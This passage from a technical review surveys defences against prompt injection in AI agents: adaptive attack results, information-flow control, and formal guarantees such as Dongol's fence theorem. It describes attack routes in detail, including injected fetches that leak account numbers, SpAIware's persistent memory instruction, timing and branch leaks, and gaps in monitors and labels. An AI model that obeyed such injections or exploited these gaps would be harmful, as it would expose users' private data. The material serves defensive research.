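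### Tests of rule-based defences

None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke enforces fixed rules outside the model. Fooling a classifier is not enough to defeat a defence that does, because the attacker needs either a harmful action that the rules permit or influence over whatever writes the rules.

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues published an adaptive test of Progent. Progent's fixed rules come from a language model, which writes a policy for the user's task and can update it as the agent reads new content. The attack tried to get this model to allow a harmful action by presenting it as a routine step that somebody had already approved.

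The adaptive attack did not succeed more often against Progent than the standard attack. Across three AgentDojo environments, the average attack success rate was 25.8% without a defence, 4.2% with Progent under the standard attack and 2.6% with Progent under the adaptive attack. Progent's developers had reported similar rates, about 0.5% to 4.2%, in their own adaptive tests with GPT-4o.

This is encouraging, but much weaker evidence than the contrast with Nasr and colleagues' results might suggest. The test used only the first eight user tasks in each environment, or 160 cases per run. By the published percentages, Progent let through five to six attacks per run under the standard template and four to five under the adaptive one. With the switch to the adaptive template, the attack success rate fell from 10.8% to 4.2% in Slack and rose from 1.9% to 3.7% in Banking. No attack succeeded in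 Workspace under any condition. The three runs repeated the same cases at temperature zero, so they add little evidence about other tasks.

The attack may also have been weak. The researchers wrote a single template by hand and did not revise it after seeing where it failed. They suggest that its innocent wording, which they had intended for the policy model, also made the agent less likely to obey. They could have checked this by running the same text against the agent without Progent, but their three test conditions did not include that. If the attack would have failed anyway, its failure against Progent shows very little.

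The choice of model adds to this uncertainty. Qwen2.5-7B often failed at its ordinary tasks, so it may have been unable to carry out some of the attacks. A stronger agent might follow more of the attacker's instructions or might be better at ignoring them. The researchers also used Qwen2.5-7B as the policy model, whereas Progent's developers had used GPT-4o. They conclude that their result is consistent with rule-based defences being harder to break but does not establish that they are.

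AutoDojo provides a stronger test because its attacker revises each injection after seeing the results. Ma and colleagues tested four defences that restrict an agent's actions, alongside filters and defences based on prompts. DRIFT plans the agent's steps in advance and uses a language model to judge departures from the plan. ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive detail, such as the recipient of a payment, came from untrusted content. The results for GPT-4o-mini were:

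| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

PIGuard and CaMeL had the same score against the fixed attack, but only PIGuard's rose when the attacker adapted. This was predictable from how the two systems work. PIGuard has to recognise an attack from its wording, which the attacker can change. CaMeL checks where each part of a tool call came from, and rewording an email doesn't change where it came from. DRIFT, which depends partly on a language model's judgement, also got worse, though from a low starting point.

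The table probably understates what an attacker could do. Some rates went down because Ma and colleagues required each adaptive attack to be a new text, even if the fixed template worked better. A real attacker would use whichever was more successful. To save money, the researchers also developed the attacks on Progent and DRIFT with a cheaper language model inside those defences than in the final measurements. An attacker who could practise on the real configuration might do better. Four of the six AutoDojo researchers also helped develop ROPE, so ROPE's good result needs independent confirmation more than the others do.

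CaMeL did not score zero with every model. With GPT-5.4-mini as the agent, its attack success rate was 1.8% (seven of 389 cases) under both kinds of attack. All seven were in the Travel environment. Ma and colleagues don't explain these failures, but some may be attacks whose only effect is misleading text in the agent's answer, which Narisetty and colleagues note CaMeL doesn't try to stop.

CaMeL also completed far fewer ordinary tasks than the undefended agent, and this problem is much more visible on AgentDyn. In Li and colleagues' main comparison, CaMeL had an attack success rate of 0.00% with all four models, but it also completed 0.00% of the users' tasks. CaMeL writes a program from the user's request before reading any outside content, but AgentDyn's tasks require the agent to change its plans along the way. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this. The result confirms that CaMeL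 fails safely on such tasks, but it doesn't show that CaMeL can block attacks while completing them.

*MetaPermit* (2026) describes the same pattern on another set of tasks, with MiniMax-M2.7. In 5,581 attack cases, CaMeL blocked the attack but left the user's task unfinished. In 4,706 of these, the agent made at most two tool calls before stopping. Typically, it had retrieved some information but never taken the action the user wanted.

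On AgentDyn with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53.3% to 6.7%. Li and colleagues explain that Progent had difficulty choosing suitable permissions from a larger set of tools and eventually blocked almost everything useful. When Ma and colleagues ran the same benchmark with GPT-4o-mini, Progent let 15.2% of the fixed attacks succeed, up from 8.2% on AgentDojo. In the daily life tasks, the rate was 31.0%, even though the agent completed only 5% of its ordinary work. So Progent's rules sometimes allowed attacks while blocking the user's own tasks. Adaptive rewriting does not explain the increase, since the rewritten attacks succeeded slightly less often than the fixed ones.

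Other recent tests suggest that the weak point of a rule-based system is often the part that relies on a language model. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) describes an agent in which a policy, fixed before the agent reads any injected text, restricts what the model can output. When a language model selected the policy, adaptive attacks succeeded in about 10% of Banking scenarios and in no scenarios in the other three AgentDojo environments. *SafeFlow* (2026) presents a defence that tracks how information moves between agents but uses a language model to reconstruct the context. Attacks adapted in three ways, including being split across several agents, succeeded 20.9% to 24.5% of the time. The label "information-flow control" is therefore not much evidence of a defence's robustness unless one also knows how the defence determines where information came from.

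At the other extreme, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) present a policy gate in *NetInjectBench*, a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks. The gate allows a risky configuration change only if a separate, trusted record shows that someone approved it. None of 240 attacks succeeded, and the gate still allowed every legitimate change in the benchmark. The attacks were fixed, so this score alone, like the others, does not show protection against different attacks. But many of the attacks were fake approvals, and better wording would not help an attacker whose text cannot alter the approval record. The researchers say the gate would fail if an attacker could change that record.

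An important kind of attack remains largely untested. In "within-tool hijacking", as *ToolFence* (2026) calls it, the agent uses a permitted tool but the attacker changes a sensitive detail, such as who receives a payment. Rules that check only which tool the agent is using would not detect this. Narisetty and colleagues name attacks that use only permitted actions as the next experiment to run. AutoDojo includes some goals of this kind, but its attacker doesn't know the rules, so it can't plan around them.

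### What the broken defences show about other defences

Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 of the defences they attacked. If those 12 were a random sample from some population of defences, the reasoning that gives an upper bound on the leak rate after zero leaks would give a lower bound on the share of breakable defences. At 95% confidence, that bound would be 0.05^(1/12), or about 78%.

However, the sample was not random. The researchers picked well-known defences to cover a range of techniques (prompting, training, filtering and hidden tests), and how easy a defence is to obtain and run probably affects who attacks it. All four techniques depend on how a model responds to the attacker's text. The 78% is at best a rough figure for defences of that sort, and it is not evidence about CaMeL or a gate that checks approval records.

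Other studies add fewer new cases than their totals suggest. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Zhan and colleagues, who broke eight defences with attack success rates above 50%. But studies often test the same defences. Spotlighting, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Protect AI all appear in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, in AutoDojo and in AgentDyn. Their repeated failures make it more certain that these four are vulnerable, but reveal little about defences that nobody has attacked.

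The sample is more informative about how much a good score on a fixed set of attacks should raise confidence in a defence. Most of the 12 defences had reported attack success rates near zero, and all 12 proved breakable. So among published defences of this sort, a breakable one has a better than even chance of reporting a near-zero rate. A robust one's chance is at most 100%, so by Bayes' theorem a near-zero score less than doubles the odds that such a defence is robust. Someone who thought the chance of robustness was 10% beforehand should raise it to no more than about 18%. This estimate rests on only 12 defences.

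A high success rate for adaptive attacks shows that someone with enough knowledge and effort can find attacks that work, not that most attackers will. AutoDojo's 28% success rate against PIGuard is probably closer to what a moderately capable outsider could achieve, and filters can still stop careless attackers. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a single successful attack would do.

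The evidence for rule-based defences comes from a few systems, mostly tested by attackers who knew little about the rules. These systems have done well enough to suggest a real difference from filters. But Nasr and colleagues stress that passing a test does not prove a defence is secure, and thirteen image defences had also survived adaptive tests before Tramèr and colleagues tried harder and broke them.

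None of these studies tested PRISM. Like PIGuard, it is a learned detector, but it monitors the agent's output instead of its input, so an attacker would have to influence what the agent writes, which may be harder. PRISM's score also measures credential leaks, while most of the adaptive studies measured whether an agent carried out an attacker's instructions. The failures of other learned detectors are therefore a reason to doubt that PRISM would still score zero against an adaptive attacker, but they can't show how far its leak rate would rise.

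## How a guarantee can cover attacks nobody has listed

Most of the adaptive attacks on filters worked because the attacker could change the wording until the filter missed the attack. A proof can avoid this problem by assuming that the language model may obey anything an attacker writes. If the agent still can't leak under that assumption, the guarantee holds whether the attacker impersonates an authority, sets up a role play or uses a trick that no benchmark contains.

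PlanTERS, a framework Dongol published in November 2026, expresses this assumption with two functions that the attacker can choose freely. The parser takes any text and returns either an instruction or nothing. The oracle determines when the model obeys. A fake order from a manager and an invitation to play a game are both texts for which the parser returns an instruction, so a theorem that holds for every parser need not mention attack categories.

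The theorem must still describe what an obeyed instruction can do. In PlanTERS, the instruction can cause a single tool call, run a short program, or corrupt an answer that the agent uses later. A proof about single calls covers every way of persuading the model to make one, including ways nobody has thought of yet, but it doesn't cover an injection that works by overwriting the agent's memory. So a guarantee can cover new ways of persuading the model much more easily than new effects of an obeyed instruction.

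### Noninterference

A proof also needs an exact definition of a leak. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) proposed one for computers with many users in *Security Policies and Security Models*. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. This means that if all the first group's commands were deleted from the computer's history, the second group's output would not change.

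For an agent, the secret takes the place of the first group's commands. Let Obs(*a*, *s*) be everything the attacker observes when the planted content is *a* and the secret is *s*. The agent satisfies noninterference if:

Obs(*a*, s₁) = Obs(*a*, s₂) for every *a*, s₁ and s₂

Suppose an agent reads the same email in two runs that differ only in the user's account number, which is 4417-0092 in one and 8350-1126 in the other. If the attacker receives the same messages both times, the messages can't help them work out which number is real. If this is true for every email and every pair of numbers, an attacker can't use any email to extract information about the number.

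Leakage benchmarks usually check each run separately for the secret. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain why no test of this kind can establish noninterference. A system follows a rule such as "never write to the network after reading a file" if each of its runs does, but whether a run is acceptable under noninterference depends on what happens in other runs.

Three very simple agents show the difference. Each sends an outsider one message, and the secret is whether the user plans to resign.

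| Agent | Message if the user is staying | Message if the user is resigning | Leaks the secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Thanks" | "Thanks" | No |
| B | "Noted" | "Noted" | No |
| C | "Thanks" | "Noted" | Yes |

Agent C's first run is identical to A's, and its second run is identical to B's. A test that examines each run separately and accepts everything A and B do must therefore accept everything C does, even though C reveals the secret every time. A better string search or a more capable judge wouldn't help, because the leak is visible only when the runs are compared. Running the agent twice with different secrets would expose C, but this method can only refute noninterference, not prove it, because a proof must cover all pairs of runs.

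Clarkson and Schneider give another example that matters for proofs about unpredictable models. A system may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. One system that fits this description outputs the secret bit every time. Comparing the possible outputs would not reveal this leak, because they are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. A guarantee about an unknown model therefore has to hold for each way the model might behave. Dongol's definitions require this by fixing the parser and the oracle before comparing runs with different secrets.

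### Disclosures that the user wants

Noninterference is too strict for many useful agents. Dongol gives the example of an assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with the user's availability. Different calendars produce different replies, so the assistant violates noninterference even when it works as intended.

Declassification relaxes the requirement by adding a policy that states what the agent may release. Let D(*s*) be the part of the secret that the policy releases. The requirement becomes:

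If D(s₁) = D(s₂), then Obs(*a*, s₁) = Obs(*a*, s₂)

Suppose the assistant can see a calendar and a password reset code, and the policy releases only the calendar. Runs with different calendars may now look different, but runs with the same calendar and different reset codes must look the same. The guarantee is noninterference again if the policy releases nothing, and it protects nothing if the policy releases everything. The protection therefore depends on how good the policy is, and somebody has to write one for each task.

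Such a policy also does not specify who decides when a release happens. A stricter version, robust declassification, forbids the attacker from influencing what the agent releases. Dongol points out that this version would reject the meeting assistant, because the sender's email determines whether a reply goes out.

### Information-flow control

Information-flow control can enforce rules like these while an agent is running. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses it. In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. An outsider has sent the user an email containing an injection.

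First, the system labels each piece of data. One label records whether the data is trusted. The user's request is trusted, but an email that an outsider could have written is not. Another label lists the people who may read the data.

Next, the system propagates the labels. If a text *z* comes from two sources *x* and *y*, its label is the combination of theirs:

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

The symbol ⊔ combines two labels into one that keeps the restrictions of both. The result is untrusted if either source is untrusted, and only people who may read both sources may read it. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of the two. Nobody can say exactly which parts of its input a language model used, so the system assumes the model used all of them.

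Finally, the system checks the labels before each tool call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes two basic rules. The "trusted action" rule allows a call only if the decision to make it came from trusted data. The "permitted flow" rule allows data to leave only if every recipient may read it.

If the injection causes the model to send the user's mail to a stranger, the call breaks both rules, because the model generated it after reading untrusted text and the stranger is not an authorised reader.

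The trusted action rule would also block the summary that the user asked for, because the agent would decide to send it after reading the same emails. FIDES and CaMeL avoid this by hiding untrusted data from the model that plans the calls. The system stores the emails in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model passes the variable to a separate, quarantined model that has no tools, and the system stores the resulting summary in a second variable. The planning model then sends the second variable to the manager without reading it.

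The choices of tool and recipient now depend only on the user's request, so they are trusted. The injection can still make the quarantined model write a misleading summary, but it can't change who receives it.

### What CaMeL, FIDES and GAAP guarantee

GAAP, a more recent system, applies information-flow control under different assumptions. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, designed it to protect private data even from the agent's own language model. The three systems make different claims:

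| System | Claimed guarantee | What the attacker may control |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Untrusted content can't change the plan, and data goes only where a fixed policy allows | Content the agent reads |
| FIDES | Labelled data doesn't flow directly into calls that the policy forbids | Content the agent reads |
| GAAP | Private data reaches only recipients the user has authorised | Content the agent reads, everything the model writes, and outside services |

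In CaMeL, a planning model writes a program from the user's request, and an interpreter runs it and tags each value for the policy checks. The planning model never sees the results of the program's calls, so an injection can't change the plan. Dongol notes that CaMeL's developers argue for its security from its design, without a formal proof.

FIDES gives the planning model more freedom. The model can read a variable's contents, but its context then takes on the variable's label, which restricts what the model can do afterwards. It can also query the quarantined model for a limited answer, such as yes or no. A policy may treat a yes-or-no answer as safe even if it comes from untrusted text, because the attacker controls only one bit.

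This exception needs careful use because twenty yes-or-no answers together can distinguish about a million different secrets. The published rule for combining labels gives twenty such answers the same label as one, so a policy that relied on the label alone wouldn't detect the accumulated information.

Costa and colleagues prove that the labelling method can enforce explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. Explicit secrecy requires that any given sequence of calls have the same publicly visible effects whatever secrets are in the agent's data. It does not cover what an attacker could infer from the agent's choice of one sequence over another. Agent C satisfies it because "Thanks" and "Noted" are fixed messages that contain no secret data. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because enforcing noninterference would in effect ban every publicly visible call after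 the agent had read anything secret.

Dongol shows how an injection could exploit this gap in an agent with tags like CaMeL's. In an example called Tagged Branch, the plan gives the quarantined model the user's private notes and the attacker's email, then asks it a question. Depending on the answer, the plan sends the attacker either 1 or 0. Both numbers are public, so the call passes the tag check, but an injection can make the answer depend on the notes. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to prevent this kind of leak by tagging values with the conditions that led to them, but Dongol has not modelled it.

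GAAP asks users to leave private data out of their requests. A user might write "check in for my flight using my date of birth", and the model writes a program that looks up the date by name. Before each outside call, GAAP determines which private data the call would disclose and whether the user has authorised the recipient. If the user has not yet decided, GAAP prompts them and stores the answer.

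GAAP also keeps a log of past disclosures. If the user once let an airline have their passport number, GAAP treats later replies from the airline as possibly containing it, even in a different task. The agent can't pass those replies to anyone the user hasn't authorised to see the number.

A test by Stanley and colleagues shows the advantage of tracking data by its source. The attack told the agent to use the user's social security number wherever a task called for a phone number. Two other defences, which use a language model to judge calls or to write the policy for them, approved the disclosure every time because the number looked harmless in context. GAAP blocked it because the number carried the label of the database entry it came from. Only two of the 20 tasks allowed this attack, so the reason for the result is more informative than the success rate.

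GAAP doesn't try to prevent unwanted actions that disclose nothing, such as ordering the wrong meal. Stanley and colleagues support the guarantee with an argument from the design and with tests, but not with a formal proof. Their description covers private data that goes into a call but doesn't discuss what a program could reveal through its choice of calls. This possible gap matters more for GAAP than for CaMeL, because GAAP's threat model lets the attacker control the model that writes the program.

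Information-flow systems may also let users override labels. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia that can ask the user to endorse untrusted data, which changes its label to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate calls. But if the user endorses an email with a hidden injection, the trusted action rule will no longer stop the injected calls, so protection for that email depends on the user's judgement.

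### Relative security

Dongol proposes a definition that needs no separate release policy. It compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan, data and monitor but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if every leak it has is also a leak of the reference agent. In the notation used above:

If Obs_real(*a*, s₁) ≠ Obs_real(*a*, s₂), then Obs_ref(*a′*, s₁) ≠ Obs_ref(*a′*, s₂) for some *a′*

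The attacker's content *a′* doesn't have to be the same as *a*. Suppose an injection makes the meeting assistant send out the user's calendar. A genuine meeting request would have made the reference agent do the same, so the injection gives the attacker nothing new. Relative security allows this, even though the user never meant to answer that particular email. But no email could make the reference agent send a password reset code, so an assistant that sends one because of an injection violates relative security.

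Allowing a different *a′* makes the definition more lenient than it first appears. Dongol describes a plan that takes a guess from the attacker and replies whether it matches a secret. Suppose the secret is a four-digit PIN, and an injection makes the real agent send the whole PIN. An attacker could tell any two PINs apart in the reference agent by guessing one of them. The real agent is therefore relatively secure, although it reveals in one message what might take 9,999 guesses to learn from the reference agent. Dongol also defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, which rejects the real agent because *a′* may depend on *a* but not on the secrets.

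Removing a tool can also make a secure agent insecure. If the plan itself sends a secret to the attacker, an injection that sends the same secret by another route leaks nothing new. But if the monitor withdraws the tool the plan uses, the reference agent no longer discloses the secret, so the injected disclosure counts as a new leak.

### The Leaky Summariser and the Fenced Summariser

Dongol's simplest pair of examples shows how a change in the monitor can turn an insecure agent into a secure one. Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The plan has three steps:

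1. Read Alice's account number from a trusted source.
2. Read an email from the inbox.
3. Store a summary of the email.

The agent starts with a tool for reading the inbox and another, Fetch, for requesting web pages. The email, sent by an attacker, instructs the agent to request a page from the attacker's server and include the account number in the request. The Leaky Summariser keeps both tools throughout, but the Fenced Summariser's monitor withdraws Fetch as soon as the agent reads untrusted content.

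| Step | Reference agent | Leaky Summariser | Fenced Summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the account number | Reads the account number | Reads the account number |
| 2 | Reads the email | Reads the email and keeps Fetch | Reads the email and loses Fetch |
| 3 | Stores the summary | Tries to use Fetch, and the monitor allows it | Tries to use Fetch, and the monitor denies it |
| 4 | Has finished | Stores the summary | Stores the summary |
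| What the attacker sees | Nothing | The account number | Nothing |

Dongol proves that the Leaky Summariser leaks by comparing two runs with the same email but different account numbers. The attacker sees a different web request in each run. The reference agent never makes a web request, whatever the email contains, so it does not leak this way.

The model in the Fenced Summariser follows the injected instruction just as readily, but the monitor denies the call and the plan continues unaffected.

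### The fence theorem

The fence theorem extends this result to any plan and any text that an attacker might write. It states that the agent is relatively secure if these conditions hold:

- A trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted content.
- When the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection could call.
- No later trusted input gives any of those tools back.
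- Each injection causes a single tool call, after which the plan resumes where it left off.
- The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, so the timing of its obedience can't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's decisions.
- Outside content reaches the agent only through reads that the monitor controls, and never as a reply to a call.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the calls that the monitor allows, but not their timing, and sees no sign of the calls that it denies.
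- The run eventually ends. For an agent that runs indefinitely, the model must not go on obeying injections for ever.

The deployed software must also match this description. Under these conditions, an injected call can include anything in the agent's memory, and the theorem holds for every parser whose instructions use only the withdrawn tools.

The proof compares the real agent with the reference agent step by step. Before the first untrusted read, the model has no injections to follow. After that read, the monitor denies every injected call, and the denial changes nothing the attacker can see. The reference agent waits during the denial, then both agents take the next step of the plan. Each run of the real agent therefore matches a reference run with the same secrets and emails, and the attacker sees exactly the same thing in both.

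This result is stronger than relative security requires. Because the matching run uses the same emails, a fenced agent also satisfies the uniform version of the definition, and an injection could not extract the whole PIN in the guessing example.

Dongol applies the theorem to a reported attack on agents connected to the code-sharing site GitHub. Someone filed a public issue containing an injected instruction, and the agent published private data in response. If the monitor withdraws the tool for publishing changes when the agent first reads an issue, the theorem covers every plan that uses these tools and every issue an attacker might write, provided the injected instruction calls the publishing tool. This rule would also stop the agent from publishing a legitimate fix after reading an issue. A monitor that denied every call would be relatively secure too, so the theorem is not evidence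 that an agent can do useful work.

A guarantee may not hold if its conditions change. In a case called Poisoned Variable, the injection runs a small program instead of making a single call. The program copies a secret into a variable that the plan later sends to the attacker. The monitor detects no forbidden call because the plan's own message leaks the secret. Dongol proves in a separate theorem that a fence is enough for injected programs if the system discards their changes to memory and the fence covers attempts to read content as well as calls.

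An agent that handles a series of requests eventually needs its tools back. Returning them while an old email is still in the model's context is unsafe, because the model may follow instructions in that email. Another theorem covers monitors that return the tools only when the model starts a new session with nothing left over from untrusted content.

### The 25 verdicts

Dongol did the proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every logical step by computer. The work is about 31,600 lines long, in 89 files, and was written with help from the AI coding tool Claude Code. It covers 25 small example agents, of which ten are secure and nine leak, while the verdict on the other six depends on further conditions.

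Many of the leaks come from rules that sound protective. In Budget Race, the monitor allows the agent to send only one message per run. The injection uses that message to send the attacker a reset code, and the monitor then blocks the planned reply. Similarly, when the user approves a sending tool without approving the exact message, the injected call can use the approval first.

For six of the ten agents with a verdict of "secure", Dongol proves security only against the particular attacks in the example. One of these is Allow-List, whose monitor lets the agent fetch a single newsletter and no other page. The agent is secure against two injected emails, one asking for the newsletter and the other asking for the attacker's page. But Dongol also proves that a different email would cause a leak by making the agent fetch the newsletter only if the secret has a certain value. Computer-checked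 proofs about two emails show no more about a third than a benchmark would. A theorem covers unlisted attacks only if it applies to every attack of some kind, as the fence theorem does.

The six conditional verdicts show how much can depend on the threat model:

| Agent | Secure if | Leaks if |
|---|---|---|
| Call Approval | The attacker can't see the timing of messages | The attacker can see it |
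| Tagged Dual LLM | The attacker can't see refused requests | The attacker can see their contents |
| Permission Probe | The attacker can't see refused requests | The attacker can see which tool the monitor refused |
| Conditional Fetch | The attacker can't see which pages the agent reads | The attacker runs the server for those pages |
| Poisoned Variable | The system discards changes made by injected programs | The changes persist |
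| Spotlit Summariser | The model ignores instructions in marked text | The model may obey them |

The Spotlit Summariser uses spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues broke this defence, but their result left open whether a better way of marking might work. Dongol proves that no marking that keeps different texts distinct can give a guarantee by itself. For any such marking, some possible model treats the marked text exactly as another model would treat the original. A guarantee that relies on spotlighting must therefore assume that the model respects the marking, and the proof can't establish whether a real model does.

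### Guarantees for one prompt at a time

The fence theorem covers every text an attacker might write because it makes no prediction about what the model will do with that text. By contrast, *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee about a real model's responses, but only for one prompt at a time.

A model's possible responses form a branching tree, with a probability for each next token. BEAVER explores the most probable unfinished branch first. Whenever it reaches a complete response, it applies a fixed checker, such as a search for private information. At any point, the probability P that the model's response passes the checker satisfies:

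L ≤ P ≤ 1 − F

Here L is the total probability of the responses that have already passed, and F is the total probability of those that have failed. Suppose L is 0.90 and F is 0.03. The responses not yet checked have a total probability of 0.07 and could pass or fail, so P is between 0.90 and 0.97. If the checker detects leaks, the probability that the model leaks in response to this prompt is between 3% and 10%.

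This range accounts for the responses BEAVER has not explored by allowing for all of them to pass or all of them to fail. An unlucky sample cannot make the range wrong, whereas the upper bound after a series of clean trials has a 5% chance of being wrong for that reason. More computing narrows the range.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five open models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, checking for privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic language. They call a prompt risky if its probability of passing is below a chosen threshold. With the same budget, BEAVER proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a method based on random sampling. It is therefore much better at finding rare bad responses to a known prompt.

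Its guarantee still depends on the checker, just as a benchmark score depends on the scoring rule. The checker evaluates each response separately, so it would accept a response that revealed information only when compared with another run.

Changing even one word of the prompt requires a new calculation, so BEAVER can't check every email an attacker might send. Wadhwa and colleagues instead sample prompts from a chosen distribution and conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in that distribution are risky for every model and task they tested. This result combines exact bounds for individual prompts with a statistical estimate across prompts, and the estimate applies only to that distribution.

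## The assumptions on which a proved guarantee rests

A guarantee can cover attacks that nobody has listed, but only for systems that satisfy its assumptions. If deployed software violates an assumption, an attacker who finds the violation may succeed with a known kind of attack.

### Seven requirements for the software

Dongol lists seven requirements that the software around a language model must meet before the theorems of PlanTERS apply to it:

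| Requirement | What it means | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | Ordinary software carries out the plan, and the model can't skip or change steps | The model makes the planned calls itself and changes who receives an email |
| Complete mediation | The model reaches tools and outside content only through the monitor | The agent has a browser that the monitor doesn't control |
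| Mediated reads | Outside content reaches the model only after the monitor allows the read | The software loads an email first and asks the monitor afterwards |
| Silent denials | A refused call has no effect that the attacker can see | The refusal appears in a public log |
| Limited observation | The attacker can't see the agent's internal steps | Showing the user a reply loads an image from the attacker's server |
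| Fresh sessions | A new session removes everything the model kept from untrusted content | The agent has a long-term memory |
| Trusted channels | The attacker can't write to sources that the system trusts | A trusted calendar accepts invitations from strangers |

AgentDojo's test software provides complete mediation and mediated reads because it checks and executes every call itself. A guarantee could therefore pass a test in AgentDojo but not apply to the finished product if the product adds a browser that bypasses the monitor.

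SpAIware, a 2024 attack on ChatGPT, shows how one of these requirements can fail. A document that the user asked about made ChatGPT store an instruction in its long-term memory. In later conversations, the instruction made ChatGPT display images whose web addresses contained the user's messages, so loading the images sent the messages to the attacker.

In Dongol's model of the attack, the monitor withdraws the image tool when the agent reads a web page and restores it at the start of the next session. But the monitor doesn't treat the agent's memory as untrusted content, so the tool is available when the agent loads the stored instruction. The guarantee applies again if the monitor also withdraws the tool when the memory loads, but the developers would have to realise that memory can carry an attack.

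Even software that meets all seven requirements may fall outside the framework. Apart from the limits on injections in the fence theorem, PlanTERS leaves out:

- harmful actions that reveal nothing to the attacker, such as deleting files
- systems in which several agents exchange messages
- side channels, which are indirect signals that reveal information
- estimates of how likely a leak is or how much it reveals
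- tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs
- mistakes by the planner
- agents whose model chooses each call as it goes along

The last item excludes a common design, an agent that has no plan before it reads untrusted content, because there is no reference agent to compare it with.

### Fences, approvals and timing

Whether an agent is secure can also depend on the order of its steps and on what the threat model treats as secret. Dongol compares Late Fence, which gives up its sending tool only after reading an untrusted email and a secret, with two agents that give it up earlier:

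| Agent | Order of steps | What an injected message can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Late Fence | Email, secret, withdrawal | The secret and anything already in memory |
| Middle Fence | Email, withdrawal, secret | Anything already in memory |
| Early Fence | Withdrawal, email, secret | Nothing |

In Middle Fence, the agent loses the tool before it reads the secret. Its memory may already contain private data from an earlier session, which it could leak while it still has the tool. If the threat model counted only the new secret as private, it would not cover this leak.

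An agent that answers emails needs its sending tool, so Dongol also examines agents that need the user's approval to send. If the user approves only the tool, an injection can make the agent use that approval before it sends the intended reply. Under Call Approval, the monitor allows only the exact reply the user approved, so an injection can't make the agent send anything else.

Call Approval still leaks information if the attacker can see when messages arrive. Suppose the agent's memory contains the door code 4821, and the reply that Alice approves is also "4821", perhaps because someone asked her to confirm an order number. An injection tells the model to send the door code immediately. The door code matches the approved reply, so the monitor allows the message, and it arrives one step early. If the door code were different, the monitor would deny the injected message, and the approved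 reply would arrive at its usual time. The attacker receives "4821" either way, but the timing reveals whether it is the door code.

The definition for attackers who can't see timing also has a gap, because it compares two runs only if the attacker receives the same number of messages in each. Suppose an injection makes the agent request a permitted page if a secret is 0 and a forbidden page otherwise, and the agent then sends a fixed completion message. The attacker receives two messages if the secret is 0 and one if it isn't. This difference reveals whether the secret is 0, but it also means the definition never compares the two runs. The fence theorem avoids this problem because its proof matches every run with a reference run that produces the same messages.

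### Wrong labels, wrong policies and harmful text

Information-flow systems depend on people as well as software. Kolluri and colleagues state that these systems provably eliminate prompt injection if the data has appropriate labels and the policies are correct, but neither condition is easy to check.

Someone has to decide which data to trust when it first enters the system, and Narisetty and colleagues found this step under-specified in every system they surveyed. They report that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. Treating unlabeled data as untrusted would be a safer default, but the agent could then do less.

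Most systems also trust whatever the user types. If a user pastes a paragraph from a web page into a request, the system trusts any injection in it. The attacker may then influence which actions the system takes, even if the monitor enforces its rules perfectly.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes a similar problem between agents. An attacker plants an injection in a database. A database agent and an orchestrator both receive it as tool output, so CaMeL treats it as untrusted. But when the orchestrator passes the text to an email agent, it arrives as that agent's user input, which CaMeL trusts. The text loses its untrusted label even though each agent follows CaMeL's rules.

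A policy can be wrong even if all the labels are right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. Progent's tools check a policy for type errors and overlapping conditions, but they can't detect a well-formed rule that permits the wrong thing, such as one allowing email to everyone in a contact list that includes a competitor.

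Some tasks also require untrusted content to influence an action. A user might ask an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. CaMeL and RTBAS handle such cases by asking the user to approve the action. Narisetty and colleagues point out that an attacker can then try to deceive the user, and that people who receive many approval requests may stop reading them carefully.

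Rules about actions also don't prevent harm done through text alone, such as misleading answers, which CaMeL doesn't try to stop. A hidden instruction in a supplier's report could make the agent's summary recommend that supplier or give the wrong bank account number. The user could then make the payment personally, without the agent making a forbidden call.

### Side channels in CaMeL

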